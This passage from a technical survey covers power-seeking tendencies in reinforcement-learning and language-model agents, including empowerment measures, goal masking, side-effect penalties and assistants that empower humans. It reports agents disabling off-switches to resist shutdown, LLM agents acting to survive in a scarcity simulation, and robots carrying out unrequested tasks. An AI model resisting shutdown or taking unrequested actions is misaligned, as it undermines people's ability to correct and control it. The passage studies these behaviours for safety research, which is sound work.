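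Lyle and Rowland then gave a standard Atari agent extra heads that predicted random signals, computed as the change in a random network's output from one frame to the next. Their theory implies that such signals should help most when rewards are rare, because without any signal the features can collapse towards zero. The agent did well at Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, and at a version of Pong that hid the penalty for losing a point, but it was unstable in Seaquest. They also tried to make rewards rarer in three other games, but no agent they tested could learn the modified versions. According to Farebrother and colleagues, who used the same kind of task as a baseline, each head in these experiments learns the best policy for its own signal, whereas the heads in the theory all evaluate one shared policy.

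In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) separated the auxiliary tasks from the main one. They first trained a large network on recorded play from 46 Atari games to predict how much discounted time the agent would spend, under the random policy, in sets of states defined by random networks. They then froze the network and trained an agent whose value estimate was a weighted sum of its features. After 3.75 million steps with the game's reward, this agent was competitive in many games with DQN, a standard agent trained for 50 million steps. It also beat agents built in the same way on untrained features, features from random signals, and features from two other pretraining methods. This supports the second and third levels for the features in general, although the 3.75 million steps exclude the large amount of recorded play used to pretrain the network.

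More predictions did not always help. On five games, a network twice the standard width did best with 10 auxiliary tasks, and one eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100. The networks had far more features than tasks, so these results fit poorly with a theory that assumes many more predictions than features. Farebrother and colleagues call it surprising that networks with tens of millions of parameters support only a handful of tasks.

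They also tried replacing the random policy with the best policy for each set of states, which could make the features encode average optimal value. The median score was much lower. They attribute this to instability, since learning optimal values from recorded play means estimating the values of actions that the data may not cover. The result is weak evidence about whether information about power is useful, but it shows a practical obstacle to learning it this way.

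*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an auxiliary task that bears more directly on survival, in which the agent predicts whether its state will lead to the end of the episode. It also describes work by Zheng and co-authors (2021) in which predictions about random features improved the representation even when the main task could not adjust the shared part of the network. Here too, the main task used features it did not shape.

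### Features from an agent that seeks options

Empowerment can also be the objective of an auxiliary task. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study agents that learn a set of skills, each a labeled policy, chosen so that an observer could identify the skill from its outcome. A network predicts the skill from the starting state and a later state, compressing the starting state into a forward representation and the later state into a backward one.

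The two representations keep different information. Suppose an agent stands next to a door that is either locked or open. The agent can reach both situations in the same ways, so the backward representation does not distinguish them. The open door gives the agent more control over what happens next, so the forward representation does. The columns and rows of the goal-reaching table differ in the same way. From D every skill ends in D, so the skill cannot be inferred from the outcome, and the forward representation has to distinguish D from H.

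Bastankhah and colleagues prove that two states have the same forward representation if every action available in one has a counterpart with the same results in the other. The proof assumes that the representation keeps only what is needed to guess the skill. They also prove that some empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores any feature of the world that the agent cannot affect and that does not affect what it can do. In some worlds, however, the forward and backward representations together miss features that matter for control. If the relevant part of the world is deterministic and any two states are both reachable in exactly n steps from some common starting state, the backward representation alone distinguishes all of these states. The five-state world meets this condition with n = 1, because every state can be reached from H in one step.

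The experiments added random noise to the observations in a point maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera. The representations varied at least about a thousand times more with the real state than with the noise. In the maze, a weighted sum of the features recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. In all three environments, an agent trained on an ordinary reward did substantially better with the frozen features than with the noisy observations.

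This reaches the first level for position. In the reward experiment, using the features improved performance on the main task, but the comparison was with noisy input, so the gain may come entirely from filtering out noise. The experiments also used METRA, an existing method that treats the forward and backward representations symmetrically. In a small example, Bastankhah and colleagues found that forcing this symmetry reduced empowerment at the starting state from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero. A symmetric method is therefore poorly suited to distinguishing states that are easy to reach from states that offer many options.

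To test for power directly, researchers could train the same kind of decoder to predict each position's empowerment or average goal-reaching value in a maze with one-way doors. They could then remove the decoded direction from the features and check whether the reward-trained agent's value estimates and routes change.

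## What agents do when the goal is missing, masked or unfamiliar

A goal-conditioned agent always has a goal during training, but in use its goal input may be empty, garbled or unlike anything it trained on. The agent will still act. It might copy the average behaviour in its training data, search for the goal, or move to a place from which it could reach many goals. Only the last would suggest a preference for power. The five-state world is small enough that we can work out what the best goal-blind agent would do.

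### The best plan without a goal

Suppose each of the five places is equally likely to be the goal, γ is 0.9, and the agent never finds out which place is the goal. Under the occupancy convention, every policy then has the same average value of 2, even one that walks straight into D, because the rows of the successor representation all have the same total. The agent therefore has no reason to favour H or avoid the one-way door.

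Under the first-arrival convention, going back to a place earns nothing, so the agent should search. From H, the best plan is to visit the three rooms in turn, passing through H each time, and to enter D last. The agent is in H at step 0, in the rooms at steps 1, 3 and 5, and in D at step 7, so the plan is worth

(1 + 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁷)/5 ≈ 0.74

An agent that knew its goal would average 0.92 from H, and one that tried D first would average 0.38. The searcher avoids D only until it has checked everywhere else. If D is the goal more than about 57 per cent of the time, the searcher should go there first.

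In the third case, the agent will learn its goal after one move, and discounting starts from that moment. It should use the move to get to the place with the highest average goal-reaching value. An agent in A should go to H, and an agent in H should stay there. The table gives the value of being in each place under the three arrangements:

| Arrangement | H | A, B or C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal never revealed, occupancy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
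| Goal never revealed, first arrival | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Goal revealed on the spot, first arrival | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

A searcher does slightly better starting from a room than from the hub, because it has already checked that room and will pass through the hub anyway. Only agents waiting for their goal, like Kreps's diners, have a reason to value power as such.

The first two rows follow from Ollivier's theorem that when one policy must serve several reward functions, the best choice is the optimal policy for their average. The theorem holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. A goal-blind agent is the extreme case, since it must use one policy for all goals. Under occupancy, the mean reward is 0.2 everywhere, so all policies tie. Under first arrival, it is 0.2 for each place the agent has not yet visited, and the optimal policy for that reward is the search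 tour. In the third row, the goals share a policy only until the announcement, so the theorem does not apply to the whole problem.

Ollivier adds that the theorem gives the agent no reason to hedge by randomising, even if the task vector is noisy, unless the training objective also penalises variance across rewards. In the example, such a penalty would give the agent a reason to stay out of D. Under the occupancy convention, an agent that stays in D earns 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, so its reward has a variance of 16. An agent that keeps touring the hub and the rooms earns the same mean reward with a variance of about 3.

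### Blanking the goal in a critic or in a policy

Designers often prepare an agent for a missing goal by hiding the goal input in some training examples, a technique called goal masking. The result depends on whether they mask the goal input to a critic or a policy.

Suppose a critic learns the optimal goal-conditioned values by minimising squared error, and the goal is blank in some of its examples. For a blank goal, its error is lowest when it outputs the average of those values over goals, which is the average goal-reaching value. A dot-product critic gives the same output if its designer replaces the goal vector with the average goal vector. An agent in A that moves to the neighbouring place with the highest value then goes to H and stays there, as if it were about to be given a goal, although it won't be. A critic that instead learned the occupancy value of the agent's own goal-blind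 policy would output 2 everywhere, so it would not steer the agent to H.

A masked policy that learns by imitation copies the average action instead. If demonstrators start in every place and take the shortest route to a random goal, four out of five of those starting in A go to H first, while those starting in H choose each of the five moves equally often. An imitator with no memory that repeated these frequencies at every step would neither search efficiently nor keep its options open, and would enter D after 8.75 moves on average.

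Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained *NoMaD*, the best-known robot navigation policy with a masked goal, by imitation, without rewards. The policy takes recent camera images and, optionally, a photograph of the destination, which they hid in a random half of the training examples. It learned to predict the next movements in more than 100 hours of recorded paths from several kinds of robot.

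When the goal is hidden, several movements are often reasonable. At a junction the recorded robots turned left or right, and the average of the two may lead into a wall. NoMaD therefore generates movements with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into one plausible sequence, so different samples can turn different ways. In searches of unfamiliar buildings and outdoor areas, NoMaD found the goal 98 per cent of the time, with 0.2 collisions per run. An earlier system that generated pictures of possible subgoals found it 77 per cent of the time, with 1.7 collisions per run. A masked policy that could output only a single best guess found it 50 per cent of the time, so masking was not enough by itself. The single NoMaD model also did as well as separate models that Sridhar and colleagues trained only for exploring or only for reaching goals.

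A separate planner kept a graph of the places the robot had seen and sent the robot towards unexplored ones. The masked policy supplied only the local movements it had copied from the data, such as following a corridor.

Bastian, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *ODG-NoMaD* that without such help the robot wanders, returns to areas it has already covered and stops far from the target, much as a memoryless imitator would. When they planned a route once with an overhead camera and nudged the policy's movements towards the planned heading, the robot ended about seven times closer to the target on average in simulated offices. *PathLift* (2026) adds depth measurements to NoMaD's planned paths, which raised the average distance before the first collision from 7.86 to 11.67 metres over ten runs without a goal. This shows better obstacle avoidance but little about where the robot chooses to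 go.

*Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations* (2024) uses the same kind of masking but collects part of its training data by exploring without a task. This improves the goal-free behaviour by changing what the policy learns to imitate. All four papers measure coverage, collisions or distance to a target, none of which would show whether a robot prefers places from which it could reach many others.

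### Default policies that cannot see the goal

Some methods train a goal-blind policy on purpose and use it to guide the goal-directed ones. In *Distral*, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) give each task i its own policy π_i and add a shared policy π₀. Each task policy maximises

E[Σ_t γ^t (R_i − c₁ log(π_i/π₀) − c₂ log π_i)]

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The second term penalises the task policy for departing from the shared one, and the third rewards it for keeping its actions varied, so that it does not settle too early on the behaviour that solves the easiest task. Training fits the shared policy to the actions of all the task policies, and Teh and colleagues describe it as their centroid. The shared policy then works like an additional reward for familiar actions. In three-dimensional game environments, agents trained this way learned faster and ended up performing better than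 agents without the shared policy.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, hide the goal, and sometimes other information, from this default policy. If it could see everything, it could copy the goal-directed policy, but without the goal it has to learn what the agent does on average. For example, a simulated humanoid has to walk wherever it is going, and an agent in a maze mostly moves forward. Galashov and colleagues write that the default policy learns behaviour that is "generally useful regardless of the current goal".

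Behaviour can be common to many goals without keeping any options open. Galashov and colleagues derive the best default policy as the average of the goal-directed policy's actions, weighted by how much discounted time the agent spends in each situation. Suppose every episode in the five-state world starts in H, the goals are equally likely and the goal-directed policy is optimal. If episodes continue after arrival, an agent whose goal is H spends ten discounted steps staying there, while agents with the other four goals each spend one step there before leaving. The default policy in H is therefore to stay 71 per cent of the time, and the penalty for departing from it would make the agent slow to set out for any other goal. If episodes end on arrival, an agent whose goal is H never acts, so the default policy in H picks each room, and the door into D, with probability one quarter.

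The penalty for departing from the default is also an upper bound on the information the agent's actions carry about the goal. *InfoBot* (2019) limits this information directly during training. It calls the states in which the policy uses the goal "decision states" and argues that they make good subgoals. In the five-state world, with equally likely goals, the best first move carries 2.32 bits of information about the goal in H, 0.72 bits in a room and none in D. POWER ranks the states in the same order. An agent that headed for decision states whenever it had no goal would go to H, so this fallback would keep its options open, unlike the average-action policies of Distral and of Galashov and colleagues.

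### Steering by the difference

A model trained with goal masking can make two predictions in any state, one with the goal and one without it. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, exaggerates the difference between them. For a policy it chooses actions with probability proportional to

p(a | s) × [p(a | s, g) / p(a | s)]^w

The policy is goal-blind at w = 0 and the ordinary goal-conditioned one at w = 1, and larger values make the agent favour the moves that the goal makes more likely even more strongly. Diffusion models combine their noise predictions in the same way. Suppose an agent in H has goal B, and its poorly trained policy goes to B 40 per cent of the time and makes each of the other four moves 15 per cent of the time. Without a goal, it makes each move 20 per cent of the time. With w = 2, it goes to B 64 per cent of the time.

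Guidance does not remove a preference that all goals share. The log of the goal-conditioned prediction is the log of the goal-blind prediction plus a term that depends on the goal. Guidance multiplies that term by w and leaves the goal-blind part unchanged. If the goal-blind policy favours H, the guided policy keeps that preference, though it now matters less relative to a clear goal. When the goal input is meaningless to the model and adds nothing, the two predictions are equal and guidance has no effect for any w.

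The contrast can also show whether a robot has received a meaningful instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide whether a robot should move, and cites two studies that use it to make robots follow instructions more closely.

### Robots without a usable instruction

Jang and colleagues tested six trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The tests used a simulated kitchen with ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each model started from the same 200 arrangements of objects under every kind of instruction, so any difference in behaviour came from the instruction.

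With an empty instruction, all six models started moving in all 200 episodes. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes. The sixth nearly always reached for the stove but seldom completed a task. The choice of task depended more on the model than on the scene. Three models most often put the bowl on the plate, and another most often put it on top of the cabinet. Each one's most common task was the same under "do something" and "xxx" as under an empty instruction.

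Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every input comes with a demonstrated action and no example shows the robot holding still. Some data pipelines delete the moments when the robot does not move. The robot therefore falls back on imitating one or two tasks from its training data. This behaviour does not keep its options open, and it is not a search either, because the robot was given nothing to look for.

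They then tried three ways to keep the robot still:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never stopped a robot, and three models completed more unrequested tasks than before.
- A gate compared the model's first planned movements under the given instruction with those under an empty one. If they differed by no more than the model's usual random variation, the gate held the arm still. In five models this worked on at least 96 per cent of the empty or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5 per cent of real ones. In the sixth it let through 34 per cent of "xxx" inputs and blocked 22 per cent of real instructions.
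- Further training, in which 15 per cent of the instructions became non-tasks with the arm held still as the correct answer, ended the unrequested completions on such inputs. In two of three training runs, though, the arm often still drifted by 5 centimetres or more.

Other experiments make instructions look even less important. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained on images alone succeeded on 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model with instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot told "xxx" followed nearly the same path as when told to put the salad dressing in a basket. It also reached for the salad dressing after the researchers had removed it.

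These results are consistent with the others if we consider how much the scene reveals about the task. If each scene in the data goes with one task, a model can do well without reading the instruction. In Jang and colleagues' kitchen, all ten tasks start from the same layout, so the model needs the instruction to choose between them. They asked two models to do a different task from the scene's original one, and the models did the requested task in 92 and 96 per cent of episodes. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied the internal activity of two of the same model families and found strong reactions to an empty instruction, but little reaction to rephrased instructions or to objects that were not there.

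### Goals outside the training range

An agent can also have a clear goal that it never practised or cannot achieve. If no route leads to the goal, its correct value is zero in every state. A perfect critic then gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, and even going through the door into D doesn't lower the value. An imperfect critic still turns the unfamiliar goal into numbers, and the agent acts on them. If the numbers resemble those for B, the agent goes to B. If they are close to the average over the training goals, it goes to H, for the same reason as an agent with a masked critic. Schaul and colleagues found some useful generalisation to goals in a room that was absent from training, and Zhao and colleagues found agents planning around targets they could no longer reach, but neither experiment tested which of these two fallbacks occurs.

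The kitchen robots acted as if unfamiliar goals were familiar. Jang and colleagues gave two models instructions that named real objects but impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither model stayed still in any episode, and they completed some ordinary task in 61 and 73 per cent of episodes. The extra training that stopped robots from acting on empty instructions made no difference when the instructions named absent objects, and the retrained models still completed an unrequested task 66 to 70 per cent of the time. They had learned to recognise empty instructions, but impossible instructions are worded like ordinary ones.

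Language-model agents have a related weakness when the task changes but the situation stays the same. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on recorded solutions to household, science and shopping tasks in simulated environments. As training went on, the models paid less attention to the words of the task and more to the current observation. When the researchers swapped the task for one that made the recorded action wrong, later versions of the models repeated that action more often than earlier ones in most settings. In one case a model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

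Their explanation is that a model can often predict the recorded action from the situation alone, so ordinary training does little to make it use the task. They penalise the model if the recorded action becomes nearly as likely under a substitute task as under the real one. For one model, this raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. Like guidance, the method contrasts predictions under different goals, but it does so during training.

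### Language-model agents without a task

Liu and colleagues also replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through recorded episodes and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, still acted in 81 per cent of its responses in the household environment, 37 per cent in the science environment and 95 per cent in the shop. It mostly acted when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household environment, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time in these situations, but only 28.9 per cent of the time when it still had to choose an object or a place. This fallback is a form of copying, because the model was continuing a familiar sequence. It can also close off options, since the obvious next step in the shop is often to buy the product.

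An agent that was never given a task has no sequence to continue. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in simulated public-service offices, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, with files the agents could read and change. In 1,800 runs the prompt was open-ended, for example "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97 per cent of these runs, but in 80 per cent they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. In about a third of the runs the agent said it needed an instruction, though it had no way to ask for one.

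The agents' behaviour looks most like an inefficient search for something to do, since they spent 27 per cent of all turns rereading files they had already read. They rarely tested the limits of the environment. Such attempts occurred in 0.34 turns per run, against 0.87 in an empty test environment, and most consisted of reasoning about blocked software imports. The ten models are mostly small or old by late-2026 standards, and they differed a great deal. In open-ended runs, one model produced something 90 per cent of the time, though much of it was boilerplate, and another never produced anything.

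*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six leading models of that year three times each. The agents had a memory, could message the operator and were told they could do what they wanted. In every run, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up projects, such as designing an algorithm, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy about its own nature. Szeider thinks these habits reflect the training data. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is some evidence against a strong default preference for power, but the runs lasted only ten cycles and the agents had almost nothing to gain control of.

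In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with blocks to stack and hills to climb but no task. The agents built towers, drew patterns, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and ran experiments on the island's physics. All but one learned a jumping technique for getting onto raised platforms, and eight reached the highest point. The agent that didn't learn it spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground.

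The time on the island increased the range of things the agents could do, even though they had no goal. Cloos and colleagues afterwards gave each agent an hour to get as many objects as possible onto the highest point. The experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and new agents 3.5. The difference came from notes the agents had written for themselves, and deleting the notes on a technique removed that skill.

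This does not show that they were trying to. A file in their workspace described them as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, and the island was reset every hour, so stockpiling blocks was pointless. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that description, but they compared the groups by the variety of their activities, which does not measure whether the agents preferred positions with more options. The behaviour is closest to exploration, and an agent can explore widely and gain skills without valuing those skills as means to other goals.

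The closest behaviour to keeping options open appeared in a simulation of scarcity. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language-model agents in a world where they had to find sources of energy, without telling them to survive. Every model tested acted to survive in some way, and the agents rarely ignored energy. Some put their own survival first, others gave up resources for the group, and others reproduced at a cost to themselves. The paper attributes this behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. If that is right, the agents copied a preference for survival from their training data. An observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether the agents had copied this preference or learned it because survival helps with many goals.

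## Reachability estimates as bonus, penalty and aid to others

Some agents prefer states with many options because their designers built the preference in. The designers estimate how much is reachable from a state and include that estimate in the agent's objective. It can serve as a bonus that draws the agent to promising states, a penalty for changing how much the agent itself can reach, or a measure of how much the agent is helping someone else.

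### A bonus for exploration

When rewards are rare, an agent can waste much of its training in dead ends. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) steers the agent towards states with high empowerment, estimated beforehand from recorded behaviour. This estimate is difficult because empowerment depends on what an agent could do, and recordings contain only what some other agent did.

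This definition of empowerment uses skills, which are numbered policies. An agent in state s follows one of K equally likely skills, and an observer sees its state at a random future moment. The empowerment of s is the information the observed state gives about the skill, maximized over sets of K skills. In the five-state world, suppose there are five skills, each of which goes to a different state and stays there. At γ = 0.9 the information is 1.92 bits from H, 1.65 bits from a room and 0 from D. POWER ranks these states in the same order.

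The method uses 50 skills and works as follows:

1. Draw a recorded step from s to s′ and, separately, a random recorded state to serve as a possible future.
2. For a randomly chosen skill, update an estimate of how much discounted time it would spend in that future state. This is the temporal-difference update for the successor measure. It takes s′ from the recording but lets the skill choose the actions after that, so it does not matter who made the recording.
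3. Adjust the skill so that its future becomes easier to tell apart from the other skills' futures, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.
4. After a million rounds, sample futures for each skill from any state of interest. Average the logarithm of how much likelier each future is under its own skill than under the average skill.

True empowerment is intractable in these continuous worlds, so Garg and colleagues judged the resulting maps by eye. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the estimate peaks at the two corridor junctions and falls in corners and dead ends. In a maze with one-way teleporters, it drops sharply at each entrance because the agent cannot control where it comes out. For a robot arm and a cube, it rises as the gripper closes on the cube but falls once the arm lifts it, since the gripper then has to stay shut, so empowerment is a poor proxy for possessing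 an object.

Garg and colleagues also adapted four existing estimators to recorded data, but none produced a comparable map. One was at its maximum almost everywhere, one gave virtually unbounded values, and one was too noisy to show more than coarse trends. They explain that new experience normally corrects such errors, but recorded data cannot. Their own estimator also failed in a soccer task when the penalty for straying from the data was ten times the usual. It should have peaked at the ball but was low there. The recordings near the ball mostly showed dribbling, so every skill dribbled and an observer could not tell the skills apart.

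Adding the estimate to the reward could keep the agent from leaving high-empowerment states. Suppose an agent in H has goal B, and its reward at each step is β times the empowerment of its current state, plus 1 if it is in B. If β exceeds about 3.7, staying in H forever is better than going to B. Garg and colleagues instead train a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere along a path, past or future, and add that prediction to the policy's objective. A path that stays in H then gets the same bonus as one that passes through H to B. They also shrink the bonus to zero halfway through training.

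They tested this on nine combinations of task and recorded data, with five runs each. The bonus improved on a plain contrastive agent in five combinations and made little difference in the other four. It also helped in several tasks when they added it to a method that rewards novelty. For each combination they tried several bonus weights and reported the best, which gave the bonus an advantage over the plain agent, which had no bonus to tune.

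### A penalty on changed prospects

A designer can also use the estimate to penalize an agent for side effects. A task reward leaves out most of what people care about, so an agent crossing a room may break a vase that its reward doesn't account for. The penalty compares what the agent can achieve after an action with what it could have achieved had it done something else, usually nothing. The state used for comparison is called the baseline.

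Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. If the agent is in s and the baseline state is s′, the penalty is

(1/n) Σ_g max(V*(s′, g) − V*(s, g), 0)

where n is the number of states and V* is the optimal first-arrival value. Only losses count. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the single-state goals with a set of auxiliary reward functions and counted gains as well. Under their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent maximises

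R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, Q_i is the optimal action value for auxiliary reward i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator keeps the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

In the five-state world at γ = 0.9, with the five places as auxiliary goals and staying put as the baseline, the two ways of counting give these costs (before the division in the AUP formula):

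| Move | Losses only | All changes | Change in average goal-reaching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H to D | 0.74 | 0.76 | −0.72 |
| H to A | 0.074 | 0.094 | −0.054 |
| A to H | 0.02 | 0.094 | +0.054 |

Going from A to H raises the average but is still penalized, because goal A is now a step further away. In the penalty, unlike in the average, gains on some goals do not cancel losses on others. Rooms A and B have the same average, yet the penalty for being in B instead of A is 0.038 if only losses count and 0.076 if all changes count.

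Krakovna and colleagues use this point against penalising a loss of empowerment. If an agent destroyed the sushi on a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, the agent's empowerment could stay the same. A cruder idea is to have the agent minimise its empowerment, which reverses the sign of Garg and colleagues' bonus. Turner and colleagues attribute this suggestion to a 2016 paper by Amodei and co-authors, and reject it because empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the actions.

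The discount factor determines how heavily ordinary movement is penalized. With all changes counted at γ = 0.9, the penalty for going through the one-way door is eight times the penalty for stepping from A to H. At γ = 0.99 it is eighty times as large (0.796 against 0.010), so almost the whole penalty falls on the irreversible move. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect in a small gridworld, where low discount factors led to large penalties for every movement and the best value was about 0.996.

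### Why gains count, and what the agent is compared with

Penalising an agent for gaining abilities, as well as for losing them, is meant to discourage it from resisting shutdown. Suppose that D is the state of being switched off and that someone will push the agent from H into D unless it resists. Doing nothing now leads to D, so D is the baseline. Resisting and staying in H incurs a penalty of 0.02 if only losses count, because D is one step further away, and 0.76 if all changes count. Turner and colleagues therefore count both. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in experiments that compared the agent with a world where it had never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled an off-switch, while agents penalised for all changes left it alone. They point out that counting gains can also stop an agent from making changes that people want.

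The baseline matters as much as the way of counting. Turner and colleagues tested different choices of both in five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent could do its task without causing a side effect, and in the off-switch world the best outcome was to accept shutdown. The side effects to avoid were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt that will break it, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

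| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, original version | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
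| AUP, compared with doing nothing at this step | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent blocks the pallet, because the delivery would change the world. If it compares the world with one where the agent never acted, as in the original version of relative reachability, the agent rescues the vase, collects its reward, and puts the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized once for each change.

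That baseline has its own problem with delayed effects. The optimal value of doing nothing now includes the option of disabling the off-switch at the next step. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, when the true difference is 250. Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing the outcomes after several further steps of doing nothing. A model-free version could not look ahead in this way and disabled the switch.

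Krakovna and colleagues later tested more combinations, with 20 runs of each. In one world a human waits to eat sushi at the end of a conveyor belt. Agents penalised for departing from the starting state took the sushi away and scored 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 out of 1. A simpler penalty, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed the crate test. Every push is irreversible to some degree, so even the harmless push received the maximum penalty.

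### From gridworlds to a larger game

Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random by default, but five were enough to prevent the side effects. If values for different rewards were unrelated, an agent would need a huge number of random rewards before one resembled "do not break things". They took the small number needed as evidence that optimal values are correlated across rewards, which is another way of saying that the values share a large goal-agnostic component.

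Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted damage to green cells, which the reward ignores. They compressed each screen to a single number, using frames from 100,000 random steps, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward, because random rewards over whole screens would have been too hard to learn.

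After five million training steps on the easiest building task, the agent did 27.8 per cent of the damage that the same learner did without a penalty. In the task where new cells appear at random, it did 39 per cent of the damage and earned 111 per cent of the reward. But with more green cells to avoid, it did 63 per cent of the damage and earned less reward, and on a removal task it avoided only a quarter of the damage. A plain penalty for changing the screen prevented more damage in two of the three tasks without random cells, but the agent usually earned no reward in the task with them.

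The researchers were surprised that one auxiliary reward was enough. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value for most rewards at once, and they suggest that this correlation may also explain why Schaul and co-authors' critic could generalise across goals. The five-state world shows how one reward could be enough. An agent going from H to D loses at least 0.9 on four of the five possible goals, so one goal drawn at random usually gives a large penalty. However, the researchers did not measure the correlation, and it does not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one. When the penalty weight was too high, the agent stopped moving.

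Later work has mostly changed the framework around the penalty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) recasts side effects as a game in which a human tells the agent its objective only after some delay. Until then, the agent does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. The agent in the previous section that learns its goal after one move is in the same situation, as are Kreps's diners. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

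### Raising a human's empowerment

An agent can also measure someone else's options and try to increase them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the influence of a human's actions on the future, without the assistant having to guess what the human wants. They measure this influence as effective empowerment, the mutual information between the human's action and a later state under the two parties' actual behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour.

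They estimate it with two contrastive critics. One scores how likely a future state is, given the current state and the actions of both human and assistant. The other gives the same score without knowing the human's action. Subtracting them cancels how common the future state is in general and leaves

log [p(future | state, human's action) / p(future | state)]

up to a constant. The assistant's reward is this difference, so it earns more when the human's choice makes a bigger difference to what happens. Because the critics learn to pick the true future for each action and also the true action for each future, only a constant stays undetermined, and a constant does not affect which assistant is best.

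Myers and colleagues prove that the human's average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of the effective empowerment. This average is the counterpart of average optimal value for a human who acts imperfectly. The proof assumes that the human's reward function is random and spread evenly over the states, that the human tends to pick better actions, that every state remains reachable, and that γ is close enough to 1. The reachability condition fails for a human who is already in a place like D.

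In a gridworld, a simulated human walked to a goal while the assistant moved blocks. With two blocks the method did about as well as an earlier empowerment method, and with more blocks it did much better. They then tried three kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated partner that imitates human players:

| Kitchen | Empowering assistant | Assistant that infers rewards | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
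|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one scene the assistant waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. The other trained assistants rarely beat random actions, so these numbers are better evidence that the problem is hard for older methods than that the new assistant is good.

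*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. A programmer typing predictable code has little influence on what comes next, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The method uses a language model to find the longest sufficiently predictable continuation in human-written programs, then trains the assistant to produce exactly that much. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31 per cent more often.

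People do not always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have a reason to make it harder for them to have a child. In the five-state world, an assistant using the skill-based measure would prefer a human to be in H (1.92 bits) rather than B (1.65 bits), even if the human wants to be in B.

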